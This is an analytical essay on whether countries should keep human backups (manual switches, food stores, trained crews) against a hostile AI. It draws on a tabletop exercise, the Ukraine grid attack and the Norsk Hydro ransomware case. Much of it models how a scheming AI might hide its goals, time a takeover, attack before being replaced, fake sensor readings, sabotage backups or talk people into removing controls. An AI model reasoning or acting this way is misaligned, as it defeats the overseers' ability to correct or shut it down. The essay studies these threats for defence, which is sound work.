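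In the first round, a cyberattack had hit robots, drones, self-driving vehicles, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. Participants wanted to prepare for military action around Taiwan if China had launched the attack, and to get China's help locking down networks if a rogue AI had, but they couldn't do both.

The second round took place about a week later. Participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories. Finding this out might take longer than a week in reality, since OpenAI needed more time than that to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents.

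Participants looked for measures that would make sense whoever the attacker was. They suggested strengthening defences around critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. Many human backups also make sense whoever the attacker is, since a crew can start a water pump by hand without knowing why the computer stopped working.

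In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down the infected machines without shutting down everything else. But they didn't know which machines were most at risk, whether the government could switch them off, or how much harm a shutdown would do. Some suggested building physical switches into the machines, in case the AI had taken over the software. Participants also wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. In one run, they realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks they needed to organise a response.

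Two of the groups discussed what ordinary people should do. Some participants thought the government might have to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others worried that civilians would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis. Trained local crews would ease this dilemma because they would know which machines to disconnect and how to do it without breaking them.

Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted a detailed response plan before any such crisis began and felt that the United States hadn't done the thinking needed to write one. The exercise is useful evidence of what experienced people found they lacked. But RAND had written the scenario in advance, so the AI couldn't react to the participants' plans, and nobody tested whether what they asked for would have worked.

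### Making a shutdown survivable

Participants worried about the secondary effects of emergency measures, and a real president would probably worry about them much more. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know the population can survive it.

A simple calculation shows why. Let *p* be the chance that the AI will cause a disaster if nobody stops it, *L* the number of people who would die in that disaster, *q* the chance that a shutdown would prevent it, and *D* the number of people the shutdown itself would kill. A leader who wants to minimise deaths should order the shutdown if *pqL* > *D*, or

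*p* > *D* / (*qL*).

Suppose the disaster would kill 20 million people, the shutdown has a 50 per cent chance of preventing it, and the shutdown would kill one million. The leader should act only if the chance of disaster is above 10 per cent. If stored food, hand-operated water pumps and hospital generators cut the deaths from a shutdown to 100,000, the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

A lower threshold for shutdown lets leaders act sooner, when the evidence is weaker but the AI has had less time to spread. It would also lead to more unnecessary shutdowns, and after several of those, people might stop obeying the orders. A hostile AI could fake an emergency to get people to turn off their own power.

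Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He writes that no country has acted on their findings. He also wants governments to prepare for shortages of medicine and power, and notes that cold countries could be especially vulnerable if they lost their gas supply in winter.

Some of this preparation could be worthwhile even if no AI ever turned hostile. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that AI accidents may become a normal part of life, so countries that recover from them quickly could keep more of AI's economic benefits.

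### Could a shutdown deter an AI?

The ability to shut down an AI might be useful even if nobody ever used it. Gruetzemacher suggests that an AI might decide against attacking if people had a credible way to cut it off.

Suppose the AI values a successful attack at *V*, values carrying on without attacking at *W* and gets nothing if a shutdown defeats it. If the chance of an effective shutdown is *s*, and nothing else could stop it, attacking is worth (1 − *s*)*V*. The AI should hold back if

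*s* > 1 − *W*/*V*.

If carrying on is worth 60 per cent as much to the AI as winning, it should hold back when the chance of an effective shutdown, *s*, is more than 40 per cent. If there is a 20 per cent chance that leaders would order a shutdown and a 50 per cent chance that it would work, *s* is 10 per cent and the AI attacks. If food stores and water pumps raise the chance of an order to 90 per cent, *s* is 45 per cent and the AI waits, even though these preparations do nothing to its computers.

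The example depends heavily on what the AI gets by waiting. If its developers are about to replace it with a model that has different goals, *W* may be close to zero, and almost no realistic shutdown would deter it. An AI with plenty of time could also delay its attack without abandoning it. A guardian might spend years persuading people that manual controls were expensive and unsafe, then attack once the controls were gone.

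Deterrence also requires the AI to know about the shutdown plan and take it seriously. But the more people reveal about their switches and crews, the easier it is for an AI to plan around them. Governments could perhaps hold public drills to show that a shutdown would work, while keeping some crews and locations secret. This is theoretical so far, and an AI might not weigh its options this way.

### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

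There is better evidence that people can keep essential services going after losing their computers. On 23 December 2015, hackers attacked three regional electricity companies in Ukraine within 30 minutes of one another. They had stolen employees' passwords and used the companies' own control systems to open circuit breakers remotely. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reports that about 225,000 customers lost power, while CFR's *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* reports more than 230,000 residents.

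The hackers had also tried to slow the recovery. They wiped computers, interfered with backup power supplies and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls so that customers couldn't report the outage. They permanently disabled devices that connected the control rooms to the substations, so operators couldn't close the breakers remotely.

Crews in Ukraine restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The outages lasted one to six hours, according to notes on industrial security from LMU (2026). Kessler (2016) likewise writes in *Lessons Learned from the Power Outage in Ukraine* that most customers had power again in less than six hours. One of the power companies had lost 30 substations for three hours.

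Manual operation restored service quickly, but the IT systems took months to recover fully, and the companies had to run their networks with reduced capabilities in the meantime.

The attack was also small. It hit local distribution, but the power stations and high-voltage lines that supplied the substations kept working, so crews only had to reconnect customers to a live grid. If the whole grid had gone down, engineers would first have had to restart power stations and bring the system back piece by piece.

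More substations would also have taken longer. If *n* crews each need *h* hours to reach a substation and close its breakers, reconnecting *N* substations takes about

*T* = *hN*/*n*.

If each visit takes an hour, ten crews could reconnect 30 substations in three hours, but they would need 300 hours, or more than 12 days working nonstop, to reconnect 3,000. An attacker as skilled as the hackers who hit Ukraine's grid, but able to strike everywhere at once, could therefore do far more damage, even if crews could still operate every breaker by hand.

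A year later, part of Kyiv lost power. C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017) describes engineers trying to work out whether their equipment had failed or hackers had attacked again. Power was back by 1:05 a.m. on 18 December. An AI could benefit from the same confusion, since crews might waste time treating an attack as an equipment failure.

### Norsk Hydro goes back to paper

In March 2019, ransomware struck Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with 160 sites in 40 countries. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attackers demand money to unlock them. Microsoft's *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* recounts that the company's executives decided not to pay. Staff shut down the network to keep the infection from spreading.

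This was the kind of shutdown officials might order against an AI, but within one company. Most of the factories could keep working because their production equipment wasn't directly connected to the central IT system, according to *Ransomware taught key lessons*, an account from Havtil, Norway's industrial safety regulator. But they couldn't have kept going for long, because they had lost their customer lists and order books.

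BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes how workers at one plant improvised. They asked customers to text their orders, then printed them using old computers from a storeroom. They bought up printers and paper from a Staples shop. Salespeople with nothing else to do put on safety gear and carried the orders to the factory floor.

*LockerGoga cyberattack on Norsk Hydro*, from Moody's, reports that the company's smelters switched to manual operation, but several plants that made extruded metal products had to close. Norsk Hydro estimated that the attack cost it 650 million to 750 million Norwegian kroner in 2019 (roughly $75 million to $85 million).

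Neither Norsk Hydro nor the Ukrainian power companies had to cope with the failure of everything around them. Hydro's staff still had mobile phones, electricity and a shop that sold printers. In a national shutdown they might have had none of these, and their suppliers and customers would have been in the same position.

In a more recent attack, manual operation covered only part of the system. In May 2021, ransomware infected the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and the company shut down its pipeline as a precaution. It ran at least one section by hand while stocks lasted, but the main lines stayed closed for about five days and many petrol stations ran out of fuel.

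### Could people still do it?

These recoveries depended on equipment that people could work by hand and on staff who knew how to use it. Both may be disappearing. Norsk Hydro already needed help from former employees who remembered the older processes, according to BTW Media's *Norsk Hydro manual recovery became part of the control record*. If the company faced the same attack in 20 years, those people might be dead or too old to help.

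Automation can also create the vulnerability that makes manual controls necessary. SANS and E-ISAC think the Ukrainian companies were attractive targets partly because operators could open many of their breakers remotely. Remote control also means crews need to visit substations less often, so they get less practice with manual controls. It isn't clear how much practice crews have lost across the industry, and successes from 2015 and 2019 are weak evidence of what power companies could do today.

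Companies could run drills to find out whether their crews can operate the grid without computers. A useful drill would make a crew disconnect the computers and operate a real substation for a day or two, because a written exercise wouldn't reveal a rusted switch or a missing key. Drills could cause a blackout, which may be why companies would prefer to avoid them.

### When the guardian controls the switches

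The Ukrainian hackers were outsiders, whereas a guardian AI that turned hostile might already run the control rooms and might have helped design the breakers. If a crew relied on a screen to check whether a data centre was off, the AI could make the screen show that it was off while it was still running.

Gruetzemacher suggests that all large power systems should have a physical shutdown that people control and nobody can bypass through software alone. Restarting the system would require two people to prove their identities in person. Such switches would make a guardian's job much harder, but people would have to install them in advance, and might be relying on the guardian for advice about whether the switches were worth the money.

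If all the manual switches were gone, people could still cut off power by wrecking the power lines. These run for long distances across open country, and even an AI with many robots would struggle to guard every pylon. But wrecking a grid is much easier than repairing it. Replacing a large transformer can take a year or more, so a crew that blew one up to stop an AI might leave a city without power long after the AI was gone, whereas a crew with a working switch could turn the power back on.

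A guardian might also have its own electricity supply, with solar panels or small reactors next to its data centres and robots to maintain them. Cutting off the public grid would then hurt people more than the AI. Crews would have to get into the guarded sites instead, and retired electricians are probably not suited to that work.

### How long people could hold out

A successful shutdown could kill a great many people. Hospitals would run out of generator fuel, water pumps would stop and refrigerated medicines would spoil. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital systems for only a few days could badly disrupt supply chains, and losing power could affect life support for billions of people. The death toll would depend on the season, how much of the grid was off and for how long.

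The length of the shutdown depends on how hard it is to remove the AI. Suppose specialists need 90 days to find and delete its copies. A town with a few days of food would have to reconnect long before they finished, and the AI might return. The town could wait for them if it had its own water and four and a half months of food, the amount stored in Swiss bunkers.

The AI could try to prolong the search by hiding more copies of itself. Hiding another thousand might take almost no effort, and more people would die each day the power stayed off. If people had to choose between a complete shutdown and no shutdown, the AI could probably outlast them.

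But crews who could restore power selectively might avoid that choice by reconnecting other services as specialists cleared them. People could live with a partial blackout for much longer than a total one, as long as the AI had no power supply of its own.

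## What a human backup is worth

Storing months of food for a whole country costs money every year, and so does paying crews to practise jobs that a guardian AI already does. Whether the money is well spent depends on how much a backup would help against the attackers people might actually face, and on what else the money could buy.

### Adding up the gain

Suppose a hostile failure happens. Let P(*k*) be the chance that the attacker is of kind *k*, and let Δ*R*(*k*) be the amount by which a backup raises people's chance of recovery against that kind. Recovery here means that most people survive and regain control. The gain from the backup is then

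*G* = Σ P(*k*) × Δ*R*(*k*),

where the sum covers every kind of attacker. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Attacker | Probability | Recovery without a backup | Recovery with a backup | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial but undamaged | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| Damaged | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03 |

The total gain is 0.07, or seven percentage points. So someone can be certain that a backup is useless against a whole attacker, expect to face one in 70 per cent of hostile failures, and still have a reason to want a backup, because it can help in the other 30 per cent.

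To compare the gain with the cost, we also need the chance that a hostile failure happens at all. If that chance is 5 per cent over the next 20 years, and everyone dies unless people recover, the backup saves 0.05 × 0.07 × 8 billion lives, or 28 million on average. At $100 billion a year for those 20 years, it would cost about $71,000 per life. American regulators usually value a saved life at more than $10 million, so by their standard the backup would be worth its cost even if a hostile failure were a hundred times less likely.

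These numbers aren't enough to decide how much to spend on a backup, because nobody has measured how much one raises the chance of recovery against any AI. Still, it seems that a backup can be worth having even under very pessimistic assumptions about the worst case. The formula also leaves out smaller benefits, such as a few more years of life for people who have their own water but never regain control.

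### An attacker that chooses its moment

The best objection to this calculation is that a hostile AI can choose when to attack, whereas the example treats the kind of attacker as a matter of luck. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) summarises the usual argument that an AI smarter than humans has an incentive to hide its true objective until humans can no longer interfere. Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), describes a schemer that performs well while it lies in wait.

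An AI like that would try not to attack too early. It could wait until robots could replace any human workers it needed, and until any rival AI that might oppose it was gone or had agreed to a deal. Yudkowsky and Soares are blunter in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." In their view, an AI that makes clumsy mistakes and leaves people time to shut it down isn't the kind that can kill everyone.

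A guardian could also use the time to weaken the backup. It might recommend a cheaper type of breaker that jams, or schedule every drill for a week when the experienced staff are away. The backup could still appear to be in working order. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) describes how Stuxnet sped up Iran's centrifuges in short bursts, which damaged them without destroying them, and kept the control panel from showing the change. Stuxnet went undetected for 17 months. A guardian could similarly make an empty fuel tank read as full.

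If attackers are this patient, the probabilities should change. With 0.95 for a whole attacker, 0.04 for a partial but undamaged one and 0.01 for a damaged one, the gain is

*G* = 0.95 × 0 + 0.04 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.011.

That is less than a sixth of the original figure. If the guardian's sabotage also halves how much the backup helps, the gain falls to 0.0055.

We can't infer the probabilities from a list of possible attackers, and this objection considerably weakens the case for a backup, but it doesn't reduce the gain to zero. On the earlier assumptions, a gain of 0.011 would still save 4.4 million lives on average, at about $455,000 each.

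Sabotage is also risky for the guardian. If it had to tamper with 200 separate sites, and each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of discovery, it would have only a 13 per cent chance of finishing undetected. This is a reason to have many small stores and workshops instead of one national depot. But the guardian could avoid that risk by persuading people to close the sites to save money, so people would need to keep it out of decisions about the backup's budget as well as its equipment.

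### The costs of waiting

Axelrod and Iliev modeled a similar decision, in which a country has a secret way into an enemy's computers and must choose when to use it. Using it may reveal it, but the enemy may also find and fix the flaw while the country waits. They call the chance that an unused method still works a year later its *persistence*, and the chance that it still works after use its *stealth*.

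In Axelrod and Iliev's main example, the roll of a die determines how much is at stake each year. If persistence is only 10 per cent, a country should attack at once, even on a 1. If persistence is 100 per cent, it should wait for at least a 4. They conclude that waiting is better when persistence is high, stealth is low and the highest stakes are rare.

A hostile AI would have reason to be patient, because it would gain enormously from a successful takeover and a failed attempt would probably expose it. How long it should wait therefore depends heavily on its persistence, meaning its chance of staying in place, undiscovered and with the same goals.

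It might not be able to count on that. *Can the AI afford to wait*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that further training could change the AI's goals. People might not care if one strange goal replaced another, but for the AI it would be a disaster. The developers might also abandon the model for unrelated reasons, such as another model overtaking it or the board firing the chief executive. The essay suggests that the first AI capable of a takeover might still be worse than humans at many mental tasks, and might attack before it was ready because waiting was too risky.

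Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, puts numbers on this. An AI receives a reward *r* in every period until people shut it down, which happens with probability *p* per period. It values each period's reward at *γ* times the previous one's. Carrying on peacefully is worth

*r* / (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)),

while taking over immediately, at a one-off cost *C*, is worth

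−*C* + *γr* / (1 − *γ*).

With *r* = 1, *γ* = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01, carrying on is worth about 50 and taking over is worth 99 − *C*, so the AI should take over if the cost *C* is less than about 49. In this model it should act at once or never, because waiting only adds to the risk of a shutdown.

However, Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, and a partial attacker can't assume that. If failure meant deletion, the AI in this example would need at least a 51 per cent chance of success, even if the attempt cost nothing. Waiting can also make sense if the AI's chances are improving. Let *q*₀ be its chance of success now, *q*₁ its chance next year, and *h* the chance that people replace or discover it in between. An AI that cares only about winning eventually should wait if

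(1 − *h*) *q*₁ > *q*₀.

With *h* at 30 per cent, an AI whose chances of success would rise from 10 to 50 per cent should wait, since waiting gives it a 35 per cent chance overall. An AI whose chances would rise from 80 to 90 per cent should attack now. An AI whose chances are stuck at 10 per cent should also attack now, unless it has a better option. The drawbacks of waiting are therefore most likely to provoke early attacks from AIs that won't get much stronger, such as a model that its developers are about to replace.

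Patient AIs may also never get to attack. Of 100 hostile AIs, 95 might need ten years to become whole while five attack immediately. If people have a 20 per cent chance each year of replacing or discovering each patient AI, only about ten of the 95 will last long enough to attack. Partial attackers would then be 5 per cent of the hostile AIs but carry out about a third of the attacks, which would return the gain from a backup to roughly 0.07.

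That calculation assumes that replacing a hostile AI gets rid of its goals. If each guardian helps train the next, it might pass on its goals and so lose little by being replaced. *Can the AI afford to wait* accepts that an AI might not mind a successor with goals similar enough to its own.

Some AIs might also attack too early or too late because they reason badly about their own future. Readers of the essay disagreed about this. One expected any AI with more than about a 5 per cent chance of a successful takeover to behave quite rationally. Another thought an AI could be good at understanding the world without being good at deciding how much to trust its future self. A third argued that an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined would probably try less risky ways of getting what it wanted before considering a takeover.

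People have their own reason not to wait. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) assumes that people's leverage shrinks as AI improves, and notes conflict theory's prediction that a declining side may prefer to act while it still can. In *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021), a model of conflicts between states, a declining power holds back if war would harm it enough. A backup would make a shutdown less harmful to people, so they might act sooner, and an AI that planned to wait ten years would have to allow for that.

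Mohseni also works out how much leverage people would need against an AI that no longer depends on them and doesn't care about them. If the AI's technology lets people get *s* times as much out of their resources as before, they need a share of 1/*s* to be as well off as they were without it. In the model, the AI will accept a deal that leaves them better off than they were only if they could destroy more than 1/*s* of its potential output. With *s* = 5, they would have to threaten more than 20 per cent. Switches that could cut off 30 per cent of the AI's output today would be enough. But if the AI's output grew tenfold, with all the growth in places the switches couldn't reach, they would threaten only 3 per cent, which would be too little however well the backup was maintained.

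### Could a backup make things worse by delaying the attack?

A backup that makes an early attack harder might give an AI a reason to wait until the backup is complete. This is separate from any deterrent effect of a credible shutdown. Suppose an AI has a 40 per cent chance of success now and a 50 per cent chance next year, and *h* is again 30 per cent. It should attack now, because waiting reduces its chance to 35 per cent. If a backup cuts its chances to 20 per cent now and 45 per cent next year, it should wait, because waiting gives it a 31.5 per cent chance.

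People would then face a stronger attacker, but the AI's overall chance of success would have fallen from 40 per cent to 31.5 per cent. More generally, if a backup lowers the AI's chance of success at some dates and raises it at none, the AI can't be better off than it was without the backup, whatever date it chooses. It can be exactly as well off if it was always going to wait until the backup no longer mattered.

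A hurried attack is also easier to survive. After Stuxnet became public, Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco. The attack affected 30,000 workstations, but it contained mistakes that suggested haste and never reached the company's critical infrastructure, which ran on isolated networks. According to Axelrod and Iliev, the clean-up took less than a week.

But people who survive an attack by one AI could still face an attack by another. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that an AI with a 10 per cent chance of success might attack because stronger AIs were coming, but argues that an AI with a 95 per cent chance would still be a new kind of problem. A backup that defeats the weaker AI therefore gives people a warning and time to act on it, and its lasting value depends on how they use that time.

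Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would do much after a warning. They point out that Covid-19 didn't lead to a global ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory leak was a plausible cause of the pandemic. *Preparing for a warning shot* is more hopeful that a warning will come, because AI abilities are uneven and developers keep changing the models. But its author complains that almost nobody is planning what to do afterwards, and a backup without such a plan might only postpone defeat.

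### Three layers against one enemy

The extinction formula from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues has three factors, one for each layer of defence: prevention (*c*), response (*g*) and resilience (*e*). A human backup belongs mostly to response and resilience.

Since halving any factor halves the risk, the three researchers advise people to ask which factor they can halve the most times with their budget. The cheapest improvements to one layer soon run out, so a large budget should usually cover all three. A small budget may be better spent on one.

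Multiplying attackers' average chances of getting past each layer of defence can badly underestimate the risk from an intelligent enemy. If attackers have on average a 10 per cent chance of getting past each of three layers, and the layers fail independently, only one attacker in 1,000 gets past all three. Suppose instead that one attacker in ten is capable enough to have a 90 per cent chance at every layer, while the others have a chance of about 1 per cent. The average at each layer is still about 10 per cent, but the chance of getting past all three is 7.3 per cent, about 73 times as high.

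The formula *p* = *c* × *g* × *e* is still correct, because *g* and *e* are the chances that a danger gets past the later layers once it has beaten the earlier ones. An attacker that has beaten prevention is probably capable. In this example, *c* is 0.10, *g* is about 0.81 and *e* is about 0.90. Factors that close to 1 are usually hard to halve, so the next dollar would be better spent on prevention.

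The layers may also depend on the same machine. A single guardian could be responsible for detecting hostile AIs, running the emergency response and managing the food stores, so all three layers would fail together if it became hostile. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they haven't considered interactions between layers, though they discuss how one disaster can weaken the defences against another. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway after a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights there and the congestion kept planes from using their usual separate taxi routes. A hostile AI could deliberately create a similar combination, for example by causing a blackout that used up the hospitals' generator fuel a week before its main attack.

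A backup is therefore worth more the less it has in common with the guardian, even if that means duplicating what the guardian already provides.

### What else the money could buy

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, wrote the essay that calls other kinds of resilience meaningless if humanity goes extinct. Krueger (2026) wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI. He concedes that other measures may reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level. He could accept every number in the first example and still oppose spending money on a backup before a ban is in place.

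We can compare the two approaches with the same invented numbers. If *H* is the chance of a hostile failure and *R* is the chance of recovering from one, the chance of a failure that people don't recover from is

*H*(1 − *R*).

In the first example, a backup raises *R* from 0.10 to 0.17, which cuts this chance by about 8 per cent. Spending the same money on prevention would be better if it reduced *H* by more than 8 per cent of its current value. With the patient attacker's probabilities, the threshold is only about 1 per cent. Anyone who thinks a treaty could halve the chance of a hostile failure should therefore fund the treaty first.

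The money for backups might not be available for a treaty anyway, since a city wouldn't otherwise spend its water pump budget on diplomats. Gruetzemacher argues that resilience is politically easier than slowing down AI, and that people have neglected it partly because they assume a loss of control would be unmanageable. Attention may be harder to share than money. A minister who has an hour a month for AI might spend it on pumps because they are easier to agree on than a ban.

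False reassurance could do more damage than the expense. If people feel safer because they have a backup, they may give the guardian more power or check it less carefully, which would raise *H*. In the first example, the backup does more harm than good if it raises the chance of a hostile failure from 5 per cent to more than about 5.4 per cent. With the patient attacker's probabilities, an increase to 5.06 per cent would be enough. Nobody knows whether a backup would have this effect, and it might do the opposite, since crews who kept finding the guardian's mistakes during drills would probably trust it less. Governments could reduce the danger by ignoring the backup when they decide how much power a guardian should have.

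The net cost of a backup may also be lower than it looks, because a backup would help in other emergencies. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. The paper is about rival states, but the same reasoning supports a backup, which would also be useful if the guardian broke down without turning hostile. *No Place to Hide?*, which compares how well different regions would withstand global catastrophes, finds that growing enough food locally and avoiding single points of failure help against many of them, including cyberattacks, solar storms and pandemics.

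If a country would pay for 80 per cent of its backup for those reasons anyway, only the other 20 per cent is a cost of preparing for a hostile AI. That would cut the cost per life from $455,000 to about $91,000, even with the patient attacker's probabilities. That 20 per cent would go on things with few other uses, such as manual switches for data centres and crews to guard them.
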